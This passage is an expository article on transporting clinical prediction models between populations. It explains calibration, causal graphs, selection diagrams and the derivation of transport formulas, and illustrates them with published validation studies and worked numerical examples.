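# Transporting clinical prediction models with selection diagrams and transport formulas: the causal knowledge required and the points of failure

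## Why a prediction model's accuracy changes between populations

A clinical prediction model is an equation or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or scan findings, to estimate the probability of a medical outcome. These facts are called predictors and written X, and the outcome is written Y. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a future event, such as a heart attack within ten years. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient already has an unconfirmed condition, for example that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Researchers fit the model to the records of one group of patients, the source population, and doctors then use it on another group, the target population, where its predicted risks are often wrong. Transport methods try to correct those risks by combining data from both populations with knowledge of what causes what.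 These methods originated in work that the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim published in 2011.

After a needle biopsy of the lung, air can leak into the chest, and some patients then need a drain. In *Development and validation of a nomogram for predicting chest drainage*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used nine predictors available before the biopsy to fit a model to 2,092 patients at a hospital in China, 6.1% of whom had needed a drain. They then applied the model, with its coefficients unchanged, to 400 patients at a second Chinese hospital. It predicted an average risk of 5.9%, but 8.5% of the patients needed a drain.

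### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a risk of 10%, about ten of them should have the event. The biopsy model was miscalibrated at the second hospital, where it predicted about 24 drains and there were 34.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). A value of 0.75 means that in 75% of pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, the model gives the higher risk to the patient with the outcome. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The biopsy model's AUC fell from 0.766 at the first hospital, after correction for overfitting, to 0.683 at the second. With only 34 events,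 the second estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.58 to 0.78), and Liang and colleagues call their validation preliminary. A drop of this size is ordinary, though. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models used in intensive care, found that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in outside cohorts.

A model can lose calibration but keep its discrimination, because doubling everyone's risk does not change their ranking. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, judge calibration to be the less stable of the two across places and times. They give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, but its average predicted risk rose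 from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Such errors matter when doctors act on a risk threshold. If the rule is to biopsy the prostate when the risk of high-grade cancer reaches 10%, a model that overstates risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies.

### What can differ between two populations

The probability that a patient has predictor values x and outcome y is P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x), where P(x) is how common those predictor values are and P(y|x) is how often patients with them have the outcome. P\*(x) and P\*(y|x) are the same quantities in the target population. Either factor can differ between the two populations, and so can the meaning of the recorded values.

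A change in P(x) alone is a change in the mix of patients, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. A model that has P(y|x) right for every patient profile stays calibrated under this shift, but its discrimination may fall if the new patients are more alike, because they receive similar risks and are hard to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models on data from clinical trials, whose participants tend to be alike. The median c-statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the trials, and adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68. By that estimate, the mix of patients accounted for about a third of the loss.

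A change in P(y|x), sometimes called concept shift, does more damage because the model now gives the wrong risk even to patients whose predictors are identical to those of patients it was fitted on. Treatment is often the suspected cause. SCORE2-OP predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk in people aged 70 and over from age, sex, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and blood pressure, but not medication. *SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)* (Andriambelosoa, Cavaillès and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to 4,626 French adults and reports a predicted risk of 14.0% against an observed 10.6%. Nearly half of the participants took blood pressure drugs and 29% took lipid-lowering drugs, and the researchers suggest that the model overstates risk in people under treatment. They cannot be sure, because the volunteers were also better educated than the general population and those excluded were more often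 diabetic. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* reports that a prediction tool for IgA nephropathy, an immune disease of the kidney, similarly overestimated risk among patients at intermediate risk and above, and links this to new drugs.

Populations can also differ in how predictors are measured. In data on 2,407 women with ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues describe, about a fifth of the variation in recorded hormone therapy came from which clinician did the assessment, partly because clinicians disagreed on what counted as hormone therapy. Measuring predictors under a stricter protocol than in the source population can also make a model perform worse. The definition of the outcome may differ too. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert built into a widely used American hospital record system, was developed with a different definition of sepsis from the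 one used in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested the alert in two emergency departments in Houston. There the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within its six-hour window. The Houston patients, mostly Hispanic or Black and on lower incomes, probably differed from the development patients as well, so the study cannot separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the patient population.

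It is seldom possible to tell from performance figures alone which change has occurred. At the second biopsy hospital, the lesions were much smaller (a median of 10 mm against 24 mm) and the share of patients who lay on their side was three times as high. Yet the average predicted risk was almost the same at both hospitals, so differences in the recorded predictors, as the model weights them, do not explain the extra drains. Other possible explanations are a real difference in risk between patients with the same predictors at the two hospitals, the different scanners and image settings, or chance. The fitting method, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, may also have given lesion size too little weight.

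### Causal graphs

To reason about such changes, we need to state how the variables came to be related. A causal graph does this by representing each variable as a node, with an arrow from A to B if A is a direct cause of B. Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. Omitting an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it rules out any direct effect. A variable's mechanism is the process that sets its value from its direct causes.

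Two variables can be associated through any path between them, whichever way the arrows point. Three small structures determine whether a path carries association.

Smoking is a common cause of both lung cancer and cardiovascular disease (lung cancer ← smoking → cardiovascular disease), so the two diseases occur together more often than expected by chance, even if neither causes the other. This association disappears among people with the same smoking history. Looking only within groups that share a value of a variable is called conditioning on that variable. Conditioning on a common cause blocks the path it creates between its effects.

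In a chain, such as smoking → narrowed arteries → heart attack, the first and last variables are associated, and conditioning on the middle one blocks the path. If smoking caused heart attacks only by narrowing the arteries, a smoker and a non-smoker with equally narrowed arteries would have the same risk of one.

Conditioning on a common effect, or collider, opens a path that was blocked. Suppose that pneumonia and hip fracture are unrelated, that each affects 10% of some group of old people, and that a hospital admits everyone who has either (pneumonia → admission ← hip fracture). In the whole group, pneumonia is equally common in people with and without a fracture. Among those admitted, every patient without a fracture has pneumonia, but only 10% of those with a fracture do. Anyone who studies only inpatients is conditioning on admission, perhaps without noticing. The association between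 the two diseases will be different at a hospital with a different admission policy.

The general rule, d-separation, combines these cases. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a common cause whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no direct or indirect effects in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, Z d-separates them, and they are statistically independent given Z in any population whose data arise according to the graph.

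An example with invented figures applies the rule to transport. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from cardiovascular disease alone. In both populations, 4% of smokers and 0.5% of non-smokers have lung cancer, and 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have cardiovascular disease. Given smoking status, the two diseases are independent. Half of the source population smokes, compared with a tenth of the target population. In the source, two thirds of the patients with cardiovascular disease are smokers, so their risk of lung cancer is (2/3 × 4%) + (1/3 × 0.5%), or 2.8%. In the target, 18% of those patients are smokers, and the risk is 1.1%. P(y|x) is therefore less than half as large in the target as in the source, although lung cancer arises in the same way in both populations.

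If the model had included smoking, the risks of 4% and 0.5% would have carried over unchanged, because conditioning on smoking blocks the only path by which the difference between the populations reaches the outcome. Selection diagrams are causal graphs with added nodes marking the mechanisms that may differ between populations. They let a researcher check for such paths in larger graphs. Adding predictors is not always safe, because conditioning on a collider can open a blocked path.

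### Predicting and intervening

In causal inference, P(y|x) is the frequency of the outcome among patients observed to have X = x, while P(y|do(x)) is the frequency that would result from setting X to x for everyone, regardless of what would otherwise determine it. Doctors prescribe statins mainly to people at high cardiovascular risk, so heart attacks may be more common among statin users than non-users, making P(heart attack | statin) high. P(heart attack | do(statin)) can still be low, because it is the frequency of heart attacks if everyone took the drug. In a causal graph, do(x) removes all the arrows into X.

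A prediction model has to estimate P\*(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the predictors in the target population. The doctor wants to know how patients like this one fare under their usual care, and does not intervene on the predictors. To learn what a treatment would do for the patient, the doctor needs P\*(y|do(x)) instead, and a well-calibrated prediction can be a poor estimate of it.

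### The usual remedy, and what transport adds

The established way to test whether a model works elsewhere is external validation. As *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes it, researchers apply the published model, unchanged, to patients who played no part in its development and compare its predictions with the patients' outcomes. If the predictions are inaccurate, they recalibrate the model, usually by changing its intercept (which shifts all the risks up or down) and its slope (which stretches or compresses them), or they refit its coefficients on local data.

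In *The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality*, Morasert, Tanksinmankhong and colleagues (2026) followed these steps with a model for patients admitted to a Thai hospital with a flare-up of chronic lung disease. Although the validation data came from the same hospital in a later period, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and the model predicted a third more deaths than occurred. Resetting the intercept made the expected number of deaths match the observed number, and resetting the slope as well corrected the overestimation at high risks. The average predicted risk was bound to match the observed death rate, because the team tested the updated model on the same data used to make the corrections. The AUC could not improve, because shifting and stretching the risks leaves the patients in the same order.

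*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions of the Epic sepsis model at four American health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version, which each site had tuned on its own past patients, had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. The second version also used a different algorithm, and the study had no untuned copy of it for comparison, so it could not show how much the tuning contributed.

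All of these repairs require outcomes from the target population, which can be scarce or slow to arrive. Van Calster and colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group for a validation study. Liang and colleagues calculated that precisely estimating their calibration slope would take about 17,400 patients. To check a ten-year risk prediction, a clinic has to wait ten years or find old records from patients who received older treatments.

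Recalibration also corrects an error without identifying its source, and it may be unable to correct some errors. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* argues that this is a problem for the American Heart Association's cardiovascular risk model, which puts all non-cardiovascular deaths into a single category. Where overdose, suicide and injury make up a larger share of those deaths than in the source population, the paper predicts that the model will underestimate cardiovascular risk in a way that standard recalibration cannot correct.

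Transport methods estimate the target risk P\*(y|x) without any outcome data from the target. They take outcomes from the source and the distribution of some covariates from the target, and combine them using a transport formula derived from the graph. If the graph is wrong, the formula may be wrong too, and without target outcomes the error can go unnoticed.

### Where the methods come from

Pearl and Bareinboim worked mainly on when a causal effect measured in one population can be carried over to another. They noted that a slightly modified formula would also carry over a purely statistical relation such as P(y|x), according to *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026). This was the first review to gather methods of this sort for clinical prediction. It covered ways of making a model portable during development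 and excluded repairs made afterwards. A search of two medical databases and two preprint servers on 4 August 2023 found 1,761 records, of which 172 were read in full. The review included 18 papers: 13 from the search, four from following citations, and one that the reviewers already knew but the search had missed. One of the four reviewers did nearly all of the screening and data extraction. Because of this and the missed paper, the 18 papers are better treated as a sample of the literature up to 2023 than as a complete count.

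Ploddi and colleagues divide the methods into data-driven and knowledge-driven ones. Some data-driven methods pool records from many hospitals to reduce the influence of any one hospital's peculiarities. Others give more weight to source patients who most resemble the target patients. This weighting needs only covariates from the target population, so, like causal methods, it can be used without target outcomes. It corrects for a changed mix of patients but fails when P(y|x) has changed.

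In knowledge-driven methods, such as selection diagrams, researchers use their existing causal beliefs to decide which relations will hold in the target population before they fit a model. In principle, these methods can handle some changes in P(y|x) that weighting cannot. Ploddi and colleagues find that they all require strong assumptions about the causal structure, especially about which variables are responsible for the difference between the populations.

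## Drawing the selection diagram and the knowledge it requires

A selection diagram records a causal judgement about which variables account for the difference between two populations. Researchers draw it before they estimate anything, using selection nodes to mark the mechanisms that may differ. Where they place these nodes affects whether a transport formula exists and what form it takes.

### The formal definition

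The definition builds on the structural causal model, in which every variable V is a function of its direct causes and U, written V = f(direct causes, U). U stands for every other influence on V. If the graph shows prior disease and statin use as the direct causes of a heart attack, U covers genes, diet, stress, luck and anything else that contributes.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) starts from two such models, one for each population, that share a causal graph. The selection diagram keeps every arrow of that graph and adds a selection node S, with an arrow into V, wherever V's function (f ≠ f\*) or the distribution of its unmeasured inputs (P(U) ≠ P\*(U)) is known or suspected to differ between the populations.

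A selection node indicates which population the graph describes, not a characteristic of patients. One value denotes the source population and the other, s\*, denotes the target, so the target risk P\*(y|x) equals P(y|x,s\*). If X d-separates the outcome from every selection node, the source risk holds unchanged in the target.

The two populations need not have the same causal arrows. If a drug works in one population but has no effect in the other, the shared graph keeps the arrow from drug to outcome and adds a selection node pointing to the outcome, as Pearl and Bareinboim explained in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011), which introduced the method. A reversed arrow is harder to represent. Suppose doctors at one clinic measure cholesterol and prescribe statins based on the result, while doctors at another prescribe first and measure afterwards. A single cholesterol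 node would need arrows both to and from the statin node, which a causal graph does not allow. Splitting it into cholesterol before and after the prescription solves the problem if the records have dates.

### A hospital model moves to general practice

The steps that follow use an invented example. A hospital has fitted a model to its own patients to predict cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, and a general practice wants to use it. For simplicity, the model has one predictor, statin use (X). The outcome (Y) is a cardiovascular event in the years after the prediction. Both the hospital and the practice also record whether a patient already has cardiovascular disease (N), a covariate the model does not use.

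The first step is to draw the shared graph. Doctors prescribe statins largely because of existing disease, so an arrow runs from prior disease to statin use. Prior disease also makes an event more likely, and statins make it less likely, so both have arrows into the event.

Researchers next add latent common causes, which are unrecorded factors that affect two or more of the variables. For example, patients who look after their health may be more willing to take a statin and also less likely to have a heart attack. Researchers usually mark such a factor with a dashed, two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. The running example has no latent common causes, a simplification that a real team would have to defend.

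The last step is to ask for each variable whether its mechanism or its unmeasured inputs could differ between the hospital and the practice.

| Variable | Direct causes in the graph | Possible difference in general practice | Selection node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior disease (N) | None | Fewer patients have had a heart attack or stroke | Yes |
| Statin use (X) | Prior disease | GPs may prescribe more or less readily to patients with the same history | Yes |
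| Event (Y) | Prior disease, statin use | Assumed to be none | No |

The question in the last step is whether each variable differs between the two places given its direct causes. Statin use has a node because two patients with the same history may have different chances of a prescription in the hospital and the practice. Fewer patients in the practice have prior disease, so fewer will take statins even if GPs prescribe exactly as hospital doctors do, but that difference alone would not call for a node.

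In a real application, the hard part is deciding which variables to put in the graph. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) recommends including every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the populations, and every path from the selection node to the outcome that neither timing nor expert knowledge can rule out. Simulations in *Variable selection for transportability* (Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues, 2019) suggest starting with the causes of the outcome rather than with the variables that differ most visibly, such as ethnicity or income. Adjusting for all the causes of the outcome, including those that did not differ between the populations, made the transported treatment effects more precise, while adjusting for variables that differed but did not cause the outcome made them less precise.

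### What a missing node claims

Mehrotra and colleagues point out that leaving out a selection node, like leaving out an arrow, is a stronger assumption than including it. If the team drew an arrow from a selection node into the event, it would only be allowing that something may differ. By leaving it out, the team assumes that a hospital patient and a practice patient with the same disease history and statin use have the same probability of an event. At least three things must be true for that assumption to hold.

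Patients in both populations must receive the same treatment after the prediction. The outcome occurs years later, and any care given in the meantime is part of the outcome's mechanism unless the graph has a separate node for it. Hospital patients, for example, may go on to see a cardiologist, have an artery widened or get a higher dose of medication. Later care can even make a risk factor look protective. In hospital data on pneumonia, patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors were more likely to send them straight to intensive care. A model fitted to those data would dangerously underestimate the risk for asthmatic patients anywhere that did not send them there as readily.

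The two places must also record events in the same way. A hospital may count heart attacks from its own discharge codes and so miss patients who were treated elsewhere or died at home. A practice relies on letters from hospitals and on whoever enters them into the record. The variable in the data is then a recorded event, which depends on local routines as well as on whether the patient had a heart attack. A similar problem arose when researchers tested the Epic sepsis alert against a different definition of sepsis from the one used to develop it. A careful team would draw "event" and "recorded event" as separate variables, with an arrow from the first to the second and a selection node on the second.

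Finally, the unmeasured causes of an event must be equally common in both places among patients with the same history and statin use. Smoking, diet, air pollution and poverty vary between districts. The severity of disease varies too, because a yes-or-no entry for prior disease covers both a heart attack last month and mild angina ten years ago, and the hospital will see more patients with recent heart attacks.

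If any of these claims is doubtful, the diagram should have a selection node on the event, and the team can no longer get the target risk from the source data. They can sometimes fix this by finding the variable responsible. If they suspect smoking, they add it to the graph as a cause of the event, move the selection node from the event to smoking, and obtain smoking records from both places. Each such fix adds a covariate to measure.

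A sceptic could put a selection node on nearly every recorded variable, because clinical records reflect which tests a doctor chose to order, when, on which machine and under what financial incentives, and all of these vary between sites. With a node on every variable, there is no reason to think that the populations share any mechanism, and nothing learned in one applies to the other. The method is therefore useful only if the team can justify leaving some nodes out.

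Pearl and Bareinboim concede that the knowledge needed for a selection diagram is "more demanding" than what an ordinary causal graph requires. Later in the paper they call it "not vastly different" from what any principled causal analysis of observational data needs, since such an analysis also depends on judgements about omitted factors. The first description fits clinical prediction better, because people who build prediction models, unlike those who estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, usually don't have to think about the causes of the outcome. To draw a selection diagram, they have to think about those causes in two settings.

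### Why patient data cannot supply the diagram

The diagram cannot, in general, be learned from the records of the two populations. Pearl and Bareinboim show why, using a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York. The investigators recorded language proficiency, which differs between the two cities, but not age. Proficiency affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which affects both.

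In an invented example, half the participants in the Los Angeles trial are proficient. Among those who got the treatment, the outcome occurred in 20% of proficient participants and 10% of the others, or 15% overall. In New York, 70% of people are proficient. What would the risk be if everyone in New York got the treatment?

If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers just become proficient earlier in life, proficiency is irrelevant and the answer is the Los Angeles figure of 15%. In the diagram, the selection node points to proficiency, and none points to age, the real cause.

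Now suppose the recorded variable is itself a cause of the outcome, as it would be if the investigators had recorded age group instead of proficiency. Reweighting the two groups to New York's proportions then gives the right answer, which is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%.

A third possibility is that proficiency follows age in the same way in both cities and New York has an older population. Suppose that 75% of older people and 25% of younger people are proficient, and that the treated risk is 25% for the old and 5% for the young. These figures reproduce the Los Angeles results exactly. They also imply that 90% of New Yorkers are in the older group, which gives a risk of 23%. But nobody recorded age, so the 75% and the 25% are unknown, and other values would give other answers. In this case the available data yield no transport formula.

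All three explanations fit the same records. A larger sample would not help, because the recorded variables do not show which mechanism produced the difference.

The running example has the same problem. Suppose that 40% of hospital patients and 15% of practice patients have prior disease on their record. The practice patients may really be healthier, or the practice may record prior disease less completely. Reweighting by the recorded frequencies makes sense only in the first case.

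Data can still show that some nodes are necessary. If patients with the same recorded history get statins at different rates in the two places, the diagram needs a node on statin use or on something unrecorded that affects it. Without outcome data from the target, this kind of comparison can't test for the most important node, the one on the event. Statistical tests can rule out some diagrams, but many others will remain consistent with the data.

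### Selection nodes and selection into a study

The name "selection node" can suggest selection bias, the distortion caused by how people get into a dataset. Pearl and Bareinboim distinguish the two and say that their paper deals only with "nature-induced, not man-made disparities". In their 2011 paper they add that when S represents the selection of people into a study, the arrows point towards S, because patients' characteristics determine whether they enter. *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* (Msaouel, Lee and colleagues, 2022) sets out both conventions for clinicians and notes that a single diagram may need both.

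The direction of the arrows matters because entry into a study can be a collider, and a dataset that contains only the people who entered has already conditioned on it. If referral to hospital depended on prior disease alone, the risk within each disease group would be the same inside the hospital and outside. But suppose that GPs also refer patients who are short of breath, that breathlessness is associated with a higher risk of an event, and that nobody records it. A hospital patient without prior disease is then probably breathless. Among patients without prior disease, the event rate will therefore be higher in the hospital data than in the practice, where most patients were never referred. A team that drew only an arrow from the selection node to prior disease would miss this difference.

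Authors do not always keep to the distinction. Msaouel and colleagues describe an outward arrow as marking a variable whose set of possible values differs between populations. This is narrower than the original definition, under which a difference in frequency is enough. One of their examples is an entry rule that investigators imposed, limiting a trial to patients under 65. The choice of arrow matters little there because age is recorded and nothing else in the graph causes it, but the trial still contains no information about older patients. *Towards a Transportable Causal Network Model Based on Observational Healthcare Data* (Bernasconi, Zanga and colleagues, 2023) defines the nodes formally by differing mechanisms, then explains them partly through differences in selection criteria between cohorts. Readers should check what S means in a published selection diagram before relying on it.

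### How research teams have drawn them

The most direct way to draw the diagram is to ask people who know the field. Cook, Foot and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*, wanted to know whether using stimulants such as methamphetamine makes people with opioid addiction less likely to start medication for it. They had 673 participants from two American trials and wanted to transport the result to three wider groups: adults in a national household survey, people entering treatment, and people in rural areas who misuse opioids. They studied the association of one exposure with an outcome, but the diagram would be drawn the same way for a prediction model.

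The team drew the selection diagram before the analysis. The eligibility criteria in the trial protocols showed where participants would differ from the target groups. The team identified the determinants of starting medication from earlier studies and its own expertise. The authors who specialised in addiction medicine then reviewed the diagram for gaps.

Trial protocols are an unusually good source because they state the entry rules. A hospital whose records feed a prediction model has no such document. Even with the protocols, the team lacked data on some variables in the diagram. It had named housing and depression among the variables to adjust for, but the household survey did not measure homelessness, and the other two target datasets did not measure depression. Definitions also varied, so one node in the diagram stood for different measurements in different datasets. Heavy alcohol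 use meant a diagnosed disorder in the trials but drinking on 15 or more days in the past month in the rural data.

Bernasconi and colleagues combined expert knowledge with an algorithm to build a model of cardiovascular risk in women who had survived breast cancer diagnosed between the ages of 15 and 39. They used two Italian cohorts. The first, about 1,500 patients from cancer registries, had follow-up for heart disease but lacked details such as tumour grade. The second, 340 patients from a specialist cancer centre in Milan, had most of those details but no follow-up for heart disease.

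The team first turned clinical knowledge into a graph, with a node for the cohort as the selection node. They added a missingness graph, in which extra nodes indicate whether each value was recorded, because the reasons for missing data differed between the cohorts. Then they ran a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for the graph that best fits the data. They let it add arrows but not remove any that came from the clinicians.

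Four of the added arrows ran from the cohort node to treatments, which the authors attribute to the more severe cases that a referral centre attracts. In a selection diagram, these arrows mark differences between the cohorts, and the clinicians' graph lacked all four. The algorithm could find them because both cohorts recorded treatments. It could not have found an arrow from the cohort node to heart disease, which only one cohort recorded.

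The model had an AUC of 82.9% with the clinicians' graph alone and 87.6% with the added arrows. This improvement is uncertain because only about 3% of the registry patients had a cardiovascular event, so the test set probably contained fewer than twenty events. The test patients also came from the registry cohort, which had supplied most of the training data, so the AUCs do not measure performance in a new population. A clinical expert and a literature search supported the added arrows, but the authors still want a cardio-oncologist to review the whole graph.

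*The Impact of Missing Data on Causal Discovery* (Zanga, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2023), by many of the same researchers, similarly combined an algorithm with expert knowledge to analyse endometrial cancer data from several centres, because the causal graph behind clinical data is usually not available. Discovery algorithms can supply some of what experts forget, but someone must still judge which arrows can be left out of the selection diagram, and transport depends on those omissions.

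### The baseline-risk objection

Huitfeldt and colleagues doubt that this judgement can often be justified. A selection diagram permits transport only if the measured covariates account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, which they consider implausible in most realistic studies. The main exception is a study whose investigators chose participants from a known list with known probabilities, and so know exactly how the sample differs from the rest.

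Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease in men. Most people would expect no effect in women either. But men and women differ in many causes of heart disease, some of them unknown, so a selection diagram would have a selection node pointing to heart disease and would not permit any conclusion about the effect in women.

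His alternative is to transport the size of the effect instead of the risk under treatment, which can require far fewer variables. Mehrotra and colleagues give an invented example in which a programme to prevent cognitive decline moves from Finland to the United States. High blood pressure and a gene variant both influence decline, and the frequency of each differs between the countries. In the equations they chose, the programme lowers the risk by 40 percentage points in people with high blood pressure and by 0.1 points in everyone else, whatever their genes. Blood pressure is therefore enough to transport the difference in risk between the two arms of the trial, but transporting the risk in either arm also requires the gene variant.

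An effect can be measured on several scales, and the prediction for a new population depends on which scale is assumed to give the same effect in both populations. Huitfeldt imagines a Russian trial in which 1% of the control group die within a year, against 18% of those made to play Russian roulette once. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5% die. If the risk ratio is the same in both countries, 9% of Norwegians would die if everyone played. If the risk difference is the same, 17.5% would. Huitfeldt argues for carrying over the ratio of survival probabilities, because it is about 5/6, the share of empty chambers in the revolver. Using 5/6 gives 17.1%.

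Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply that selection diagrams can handle such cases if researchers add what they know about how the causes combine. They move the Russian roulette trial to Los Angeles, where 1% of the control group and 17.5% of the players die. The target is New York, where the death rate is 5%. A diagram containing only the game and death needs a selection node on death, which rules out transport. Their refined diagram separates bad luck with the revolver from all other causes of death and puts the selection node on the other causes.

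The graph alone is still not enough, since nobody has measured "everything else". The transport also relies on an assumption about the function, namely that a person dies if other causes kill them, or if they play and the chamber is loaded. The game therefore kills the same share of would-be survivors, the people who would otherwise live, in both cities. In Los Angeles that share is (17.5 − 1)/(100 − 1), or one sixth. In New York, 5% would die anyway and a sixth of the other 95% would die from the game, for a total of 20.8%. If the researchers do not assume that the game never saves anyone who would otherwise have died, but still assume that its effects on would-be survivors and would-be victims are the same in both cities, they get a range of 16.8% to 20.8%.

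Cinelli and Pearl also apply the method to trials of vitamin A and child mortality. From a trial in Aceh, Indonesia, and the survival rate of untreated children in West Java, they predict that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive. In the West Java trial, 96.8% did. The calculation in effect assumes that the vitamin prevents the same fraction of deaths in both places, about 27%. The agreement is encouraging but not a severe test, because survival without the vitamin was already 95.4%. The prediction's 95% interval ran from 95.6% to 97.5%, which allows for almost no benefit or for one much larger than was observed. Cinelli and Pearl warn that the assumption fails where many children die of causes that vitamin A cannot affect.

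The reply is less useful for prediction than for treatment effects. The New York calculation starts from the 5% who die without playing, and the West Java one from the survival of untreated children, both of which are outcome data from the target population. A practice that knows how often its untreated patients have events could use such reasoning to estimate their risk on a new drug. But if it doesn't know how often its patients have events, it has no baseline to start from, and the size of an effect alone can't give it the risk it needs.

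The objection therefore holds for prediction, but it concerns only whether the transported risk is exactly right. The graphical test gives a yes-or-no answer, while the error from a missed cause may be small. If smoking doubles the risk of an event and, among patients with the same recorded history and statin use, 30% smoke in the hospital and 20% in the practice, ignoring smoking would overstate the transported risk by about 8%. A true risk of 10% would come out as 10.8%. If a missed cause with the same frequencies multiplied the risk by five, the estimate would be 12.2%.

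## Deriving the transport formula for an effect and for a prediction

Once a team has accepted a selection diagram, it can deduce from the diagram alone whether a transport formula for the target risk exists and what form it takes. An effect and a prediction need different formulas, and a team that confuses them can rank its patients in reverse order. Pearl and Bareinboim derived the formula for an effect first, and the formula for a prediction is a variation on it.

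### The formula for an effect

Suppose the general practice wants to know P\*(event|do(statin)), the share of its patients who would have an event if all of them took a statin. The hospital's results may hold in the practice for patients with the same values of certain covariates, and the team has to find out which covariates.

Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of covariates Z S-admissible if Z and X together d-separate the outcome from every selection node in a copy of the diagram that lacks the arrows into X. Deleting those arrows represents the intervention, because medical history and prescribing habits don't determine who gets a statin if everyone takes one. In the running example, this removes the arrows to statin use from prior disease and from the selection node. One path still connects a selection node to the event (selection node → prior disease → event), and conditioning on prior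 disease blocks it, so prior disease is S-admissible on its own.

The derivation of the formula has five steps and assumes that the treatment does not affect the covariates. Each sum is over all possible values z of the covariates.

1. P\*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x),s\*). This is only a change of notation, because s\* is the value of the selection nodes that denotes the target.
2. = Σ P(y|do(x),z,s\*) P(z|do(x),s\*). The overall risk is the average of the risks at each z, weighted by how common each z is. This is true of any covariates.
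3. = Σ P(y|do(x),z) P(z|do(x),s\*). S-admissibility allows s\* to drop out of the first term: people with the same z who get the same treatment have the same risk in both populations.
4. = Σ P(y|do(x),z) P(z|s\*). The value of z was settled before treatment, so treating everyone cannot change it.
5. = Σ P(y|do(x),z) P\*(z). This is a change of notation again.

Steps 3 and 4 apply two of the three rules of the do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do. One rule removes an observation that is irrelevant to the outcome, and the other removes an intervention that has no effect. The remaining rule replaces an intervention with an observation. A hospital that has records but no trial needs this rule because it can observe only P(y|x,z), which equals P(y|do(x),z) if Z accounts for every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. *Transporting results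 in an observational epidemiology setting* points out that the graphical rules assume the estimate is already valid in the source population. They do not correct confounding there.

In the running example, let the risk of an event be as follows in both populations.

| | No prior disease | Prior disease |
|---|---|---|
| No statin | 8% | 40% |
| Statin | 6% | 30% |

Suppose 30% of the practice's patients have prior disease. The figures in this example replace those that illustrated incomplete recording. If everyone in the practice took a statin, the risk would be 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 30% = 13.2%. If nobody did, it would be 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 40% = 17.6%. These are standardised risks, which are averages of the stratum risks weighted by each stratum's share of the whole target population. The statin lowers the risk by a quarter in each stratum and therefore also overall.

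The formula requires a source risk for every stratum that occurs in the target. This condition is called positivity, and Mehrotra and colleagues list it alongside S-admissibility. If the hospital gave statins to every patient with prior disease, it would have no untreated patients in that stratum from whom to estimate the 40% risk, even if the diagram were correct.

### Covariates that the treatment changes

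Step 4 fails if the treatment affects Z. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a long trial in which a drug prevents heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol. Manufacturers then rush to sell other cholesterol-lowering products, and people's cholesterol levels change whether or not they take the drug. Researchers want to know the drug's effect in this changed population without repeating the trial. In the diagram, the drug affects heart disease directly and through cholesterol, and a selection node points to cholesterol.

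Cholesterol is still S-admissible, so step 3 holds and the risk is Σ P(y|do(x),z) P\*(z|do(x)). The weights are the cholesterol levels that people would have if all of them took the drug. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, complete the derivation in one more line. If no common cause affects both drug use and cholesterol, people who already take the drug have the levels that everyone would have on it, and P\*(z|do(x)) equals P\*(z|x). The formula becomes

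P\*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x),z) P\*(z|x).

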